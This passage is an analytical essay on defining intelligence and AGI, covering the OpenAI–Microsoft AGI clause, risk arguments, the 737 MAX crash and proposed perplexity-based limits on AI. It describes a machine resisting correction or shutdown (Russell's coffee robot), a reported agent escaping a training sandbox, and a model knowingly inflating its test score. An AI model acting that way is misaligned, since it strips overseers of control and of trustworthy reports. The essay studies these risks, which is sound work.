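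Requiring a complete set of abilities would exclude some people who clearly have general intelligence. A well-educated adult who is blind, for example, would get nothing for vision and could not score above 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are measuring how closely a machine matches a typical adult, not setting a minimum for anyone to count as intelligent. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that a machine scoring below 100% may still have general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

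Whether a system has long-term memory also depends on what counts as part of the system. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but ordinary software can save a model's notes and return them in a later conversation. These notes give the system some long-term memory, though perhaps poor, only if the "system" includes that software and not just the trained network. People can therefore agree about everything the network and the software do but disagree about whether the system lacks long-term memory.

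*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition also leaves unclear whether a machine has to act on its own or only perform well when prompted. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is excellent evidence of ability if prompted performance is enough. It is weaker evidence if AGI has to choose its own problems, because Alpöge chose that one and suggested the original strategy.

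Much of this dispute is verbal in Chalmers's sense. Both sides could agree on what current models do well and badly, and they would then have little left to argue about except which of those strengths and weaknesses matter. The rest of the dispute is about facts, such as how often a model makes mistakes in a month of ordinary work. People may add requirements once machines meet the old ones, which is known as the AI effect, but memory and reliability were not invented as requirements just to exclude machines, since an employer would care about both in a person.

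### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, the definition of AGI could have determined whether Microsoft kept its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and according to the blog monkfrom.earth, their original agreement would have ended those rights once OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes this clause as a vague condition that only OpenAI could invoke. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from its own decision that AGI had been built.

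The companies tried more than one way to make the trigger less vague. In December 2024 it emerged that they had agreed on a financial threshold, which press reports put at about $100 billion in profits. Profits are much easier to verify than intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a narrow system that many people wanted, or build a fully general one and earn nothing because it gave the system away.

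In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed the clause's history, quotes terms under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A panel prevents one company from deciding alone, but its members would still have needed a definition, and experts disagree about AGI as much as anyone else does. In February 2026 the companies stated that their contractual definition and procedure had not changed.

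Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the need for either. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, and the payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

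## How definitions of intelligence enter the AI safety debate

OpenAI and Microsoft could remove AGI from their contract, but people arguing about the dangers of AI find it harder to avoid the word "intelligence". For example, one argument for not worrying is that intelligent machines have been in homes and cars for decades without causing a catastrophe, so more intelligent ones are no special danger.

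### Decades of harmless machines

The premise is true of machines that are intelligent₁, in that they adjust what they do to what their sensors report, but the conclusion is about machines that are intelligent₂, which solve problems their makers did not foresee. The argument switches from the first meaning to the second at the words "more intelligent". A washing machine becomes more intelligent₁ when engineers give it another sensor or finer rules, and nobody is afraid of that. If we apply Chalmers's method and remove the word "intelligent", the argument becomes that machines that solve unforeseen problems won't cause a catastrophe because machines that adjust to their sensors haven't, which plainly doesn't follow.

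A good safety record is still evidence about similar machines. Suppose that 100 million engine computers run for ten years, or a billion device-years, without a catastrophe. If the true rate were 3 catastrophes per billion device-years, the chance of seeing none would be about e⁻³, or 5%, so the true rate is probably lower than 3. But this calculation applies only to devices like those already on the road.

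Engine computers have been safe largely because they can do so little. A misfire monitor can only store a code and help switch on a warning light, and engineers can check in advance what each outcome would lead to. Nobody can list and check every possible outcome for a general-purpose AI model that writes and runs its own software. The main reason for expecting an engine computer to be safe therefore doesn't apply to the model, though this doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

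People make the opposite mistake when they treat a narrow product as evidence that general systems are near. The misfire monitor times a crankshaft far more precisely than any mechanic could, but that is no evidence of when a machine will be able to run a garage. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart had compared it to seeing the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards a moon landing, and Hubert borrowed the comparison.

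Narrow products can also be poor evidence of danger. Volkswagen's diesel software recognized emissions tests because engineers wrote code to do so. The case shows only that people will use software to deceive regulators, and doesn't prove that machines already deceive the people who check them. A model that learned to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it would be much more worrying.

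Some achievements are steps towards generality. Deep Blue's victory was weak evidence of generality because its engineers had built the machine for chess. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are stronger evidence because the model had to work out the rules and the goal for itself.

### Effectiveness at achieving goals

The best-known arguments for serious risk define intelligence functionally, by what a system can achieve. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), considers a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Both definitions are close to Legg and Hutter's but don't include a formula.

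The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can be very good at achieving goals whatever those goals are.
2. People find it hard to specify everything they care about, so a machine may end up with a goal that leaves something important out.
3. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more if it stays switched on, gains resources and prevents people from changing the goal.
4. A machine with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist correction, and the better it is at achieving goals, the more likely it is to succeed.

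Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

The argument does not depend on consciousness or understanding. If Searle is right that no program understands anything, we can replace "intelligent" with "good at achieving goals" and every step stays the same. A chess program can likewise beat its opponent whether or not it wants to win.

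The definition makes the first step easy to accept, perhaps too easy, because Bostrom and Russell don't count wisdom as part of intelligence. If they did, a machine with a foolish or cruel goal could not count as highly intelligent. The argument therefore depends more on whether real AI systems will pursue goals persistently. *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* gives a reason to doubt that they will. It describes AI as "a pool of resources", in which people copy, combine and update many models, and finds no sign that these will merge into a single entity.

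One reply is that the argument requires only some process within the pool that pursues a goal effectively, not a single entity. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. The escape shows that part of the pool can act outside its developers' limits, but one escape doesn't show that the agent had a lasting goal.

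### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the view of intelligence behind these arguments, writing in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019) that discussions of superhuman AI are "plagued by flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". She was responding to Russell, who had imagined people asking a superintelligent climate control system to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. The system does so by eliminating the human population.

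Mitchell argues that human intelligence is a closely connected system that includes common sense, emotions and a sense of self, not a single quantity that engineers could raise without limit. It isn't clear that anyone can separate these parts. She finds it implausible that a machine could surpass people in general wisdom and still not see that nobody wanted its solution to a problem.

She is probably right that intelligence has many dimensions, but the argument for risk can allow for that. If a person scores 5 for planning, 5 for persuasion and 5 for cooking, and a machine scores 9, 8 and 0, no neutral formula determines which is more intelligent overall, but the machine still has the advantage in a negotiation. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* makes a similar reply to another critic, pointing out that superintelligence doesn't have to be humanlike or unlimited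 because "it only needs to outperform us".

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, points out that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity. It acknowledges that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that progress may meet bottlenecks, but argues that there is no reason for AI to stop conveniently close to the human level. The comparison shows that a large gap in capability is possible, but it doesn't show that one will open between AI and humans.

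Mitchell's point about common sense needs a different reply. A machine may know what people want without that knowledge controlling what it does. Fable 5, for example, recognized that its reruns in Epoch AI's experiment would inflate its score, but carried on. This is far less serious than harming someone, but it does suggest that better understanding will not automatically produce better behaviour, as Mitchell's objection assumes it will.

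Her objection works better against simple extrapolation. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* accepts a functional definition like Legg and Hutter's, but argues that reducing intelligence to one linear quantity requires arbitrary choices. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. If so, there is little reason to conclude that a model is harmless because it made a silly mistake, or that it could run a company because it wrote a brilliant proof.

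### Power and control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the thing to worry about is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today have much more power than people did 5,000 years ago because they have better technology, though their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously but were nothing like "a separate species".

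If they are right, safety depends mainly on what people allow AI systems to do. A simple program that controls a dam has far more power than a brilliant model that can only print text for a careful reader. Narayanan and Kapoor favour familiar methods of control, such as monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes, and they want policy to make society more resilient when something goes wrong. In slides about the essay, Narayanan also stresses the "big gap between models and products", since tests of a model don't show whether a product based on it is useful. The gap gives people some time to adapt, because a model's new ability doesn't change the world immediately.

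*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier inventions. The paper still allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, though for other reasons.

Another reply is that intelligence, in Bostrom and Russell's sense, is partly a means of getting power. A skilled con artist may start with no access to anyone else's bank account and end up with access to many. If AI systems can persuade people or find weaknesses in software, they may gain more power than people first gave them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether restrictions on a system's power will hold if the system can plan ways around them.

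### A crash that needed no intelligence

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much damage a powerful system with hardly any intelligence can do. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

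Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee describes the consequences in its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610. Before the October 2018 flight, mechanics had installed a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because it had been miscalibrated. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The captain raised it more than 20 times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March after MCAS again acted on a false reading, killing 157 people.

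MCAS counts as intelligent only in the engineering sense. It read a sensor and adjusted the aircraft, but it did not learn from the captain's corrections and never checked the other sensor. A part that isn't intelligent under any definition can also cause harm. In January 2000, part of the screw mechanism that moved the stabilizer failed on an Alaska Airlines jet, and 88 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the failure to wear from insufficient lubrication.

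A basic form of self-diagnosis could have helped the Lion Air crew and mechanics. Boeing had designed an alert to warn when the two sensors disagreed, a check similar to the rationality tests that California requires in cars. Because of a development error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of an alert made it harder for mechanics to identify the faulty sensor.

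Cambridge Blog's *Warning intelligence not included* (2017) argues that the real danger in autonomous systems is too little intelligence, and raises the question of whether we should fear "supersilly robots". MCAS is a good example of such a system. The post also urges caution about giving autonomy to truly intelligent systems in the longer term, so the two concerns are compatible.

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a corrected MCAS in 2020. The new version compares the two sensors and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never so strongly that the pilots can't overcome it with the control column. These last two changes limit the software's power, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. They are dependable partly because MCAS cannot look for a way around them, as the systems that worry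 Bostrom and Russell could.

### Why safety rules name particular abilities

A rule that applied only to highly intelligent systems would not have covered MCAS. AI developers' rules for their most capable models often avoid the word "intelligence" and name abilities that could cause serious harm. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

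People who disagree about whether a model is intelligent can still test whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. A threshold based on this ability also indicates which precautions the developer needs, such as blocking certain answers and protecting the model from theft. The developer could not work out which answers to block from a high overall intelligence score.

The main weakness of such a list is that someone has to think of the dangerous ability in advance. A fault monitor has the same limitation. The abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation group METR. Once models pass everything in a test, the test can show that they have crossed a threshold but not by how much.

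A regulator could instead limit what companies do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. This requires a definition of which work counts, and the definition must be simple enough for experts to agree on and still apply when companies relabel their work to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements but would also restrict safety research, so they propose exemptions and prefer to count too much rather than too little. Their definition does not have to capture what "capability" really means, as long as limiting the activities it covers slows progress.

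### Text prediction as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure much closer to a single score for intelligence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in the post *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman supported perplexity as a shared measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

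Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the one that came next. Suppose that for four successive words these probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Taking −log₂ of each gives 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The average, 2 bits, is the model's loss, and its perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if it had split its probability equally among four words each time. If a better model gave the last two words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, its loss would be 1.5 bits and its perplexity about 2.8.

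Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on an enormous amount of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it. Prediction might require other abilities. For example, if a mechanic's report ends by naming the broken part, a model that can work out the diagnosis from the symptoms will predict the last line better.

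Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, and that new skills accompanied each drop, from fluent conversation to results on open mathematical problems. (Perplexity itself cannot be below 1. These are logarithms of it, as with the loss in the example.)

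Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

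Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
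| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capabilities but no upper bound.

Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), explains that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the text, however capable the model is. An inspector would notice that trick, but a company might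 find subtler ones.

Kaplan also expects that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if pretraining were limited, and he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss by analysing 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range of 35 to 75% of the original speed. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially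 if a cap led those companies to concentrate on other kinds of training. Halving the speed would still be a considerable slowdown, so Kaplan's objection weakens the case for a limit on perplexity but doesn't defeat it.

Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than their argument suggests. Kaplan would add an overall capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity misses "at least half the picture" but still wants every company to publish its scores, even if differences in data and method limit comparisons to models from the same family. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that progress in monitoring deserves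 at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

An overall capability score also has problems. *General capability* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. It compares loss to reaction time, which is related to intelligence but is not a measure of it. Mitchell's objection is therefore a bigger problem for these metrics than for the argument that AI is dangerous. A machine can outperform people even if there is no single scale of intelligence, but any limit on how far it may do so has to apply to something measurable.

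Perplexity is a particularly awkward measure for a limit set relative to human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small language models. On this measure AI passed human ability years ago, when it could do far less than it can now. Altman and Brockman's suggestion for the first threshold avoids this comparison because it depends on whether people can still monitor what the models do. A perplexity score could then mark the limit, but only tests of monitoring could show whether the limit is in the right place.
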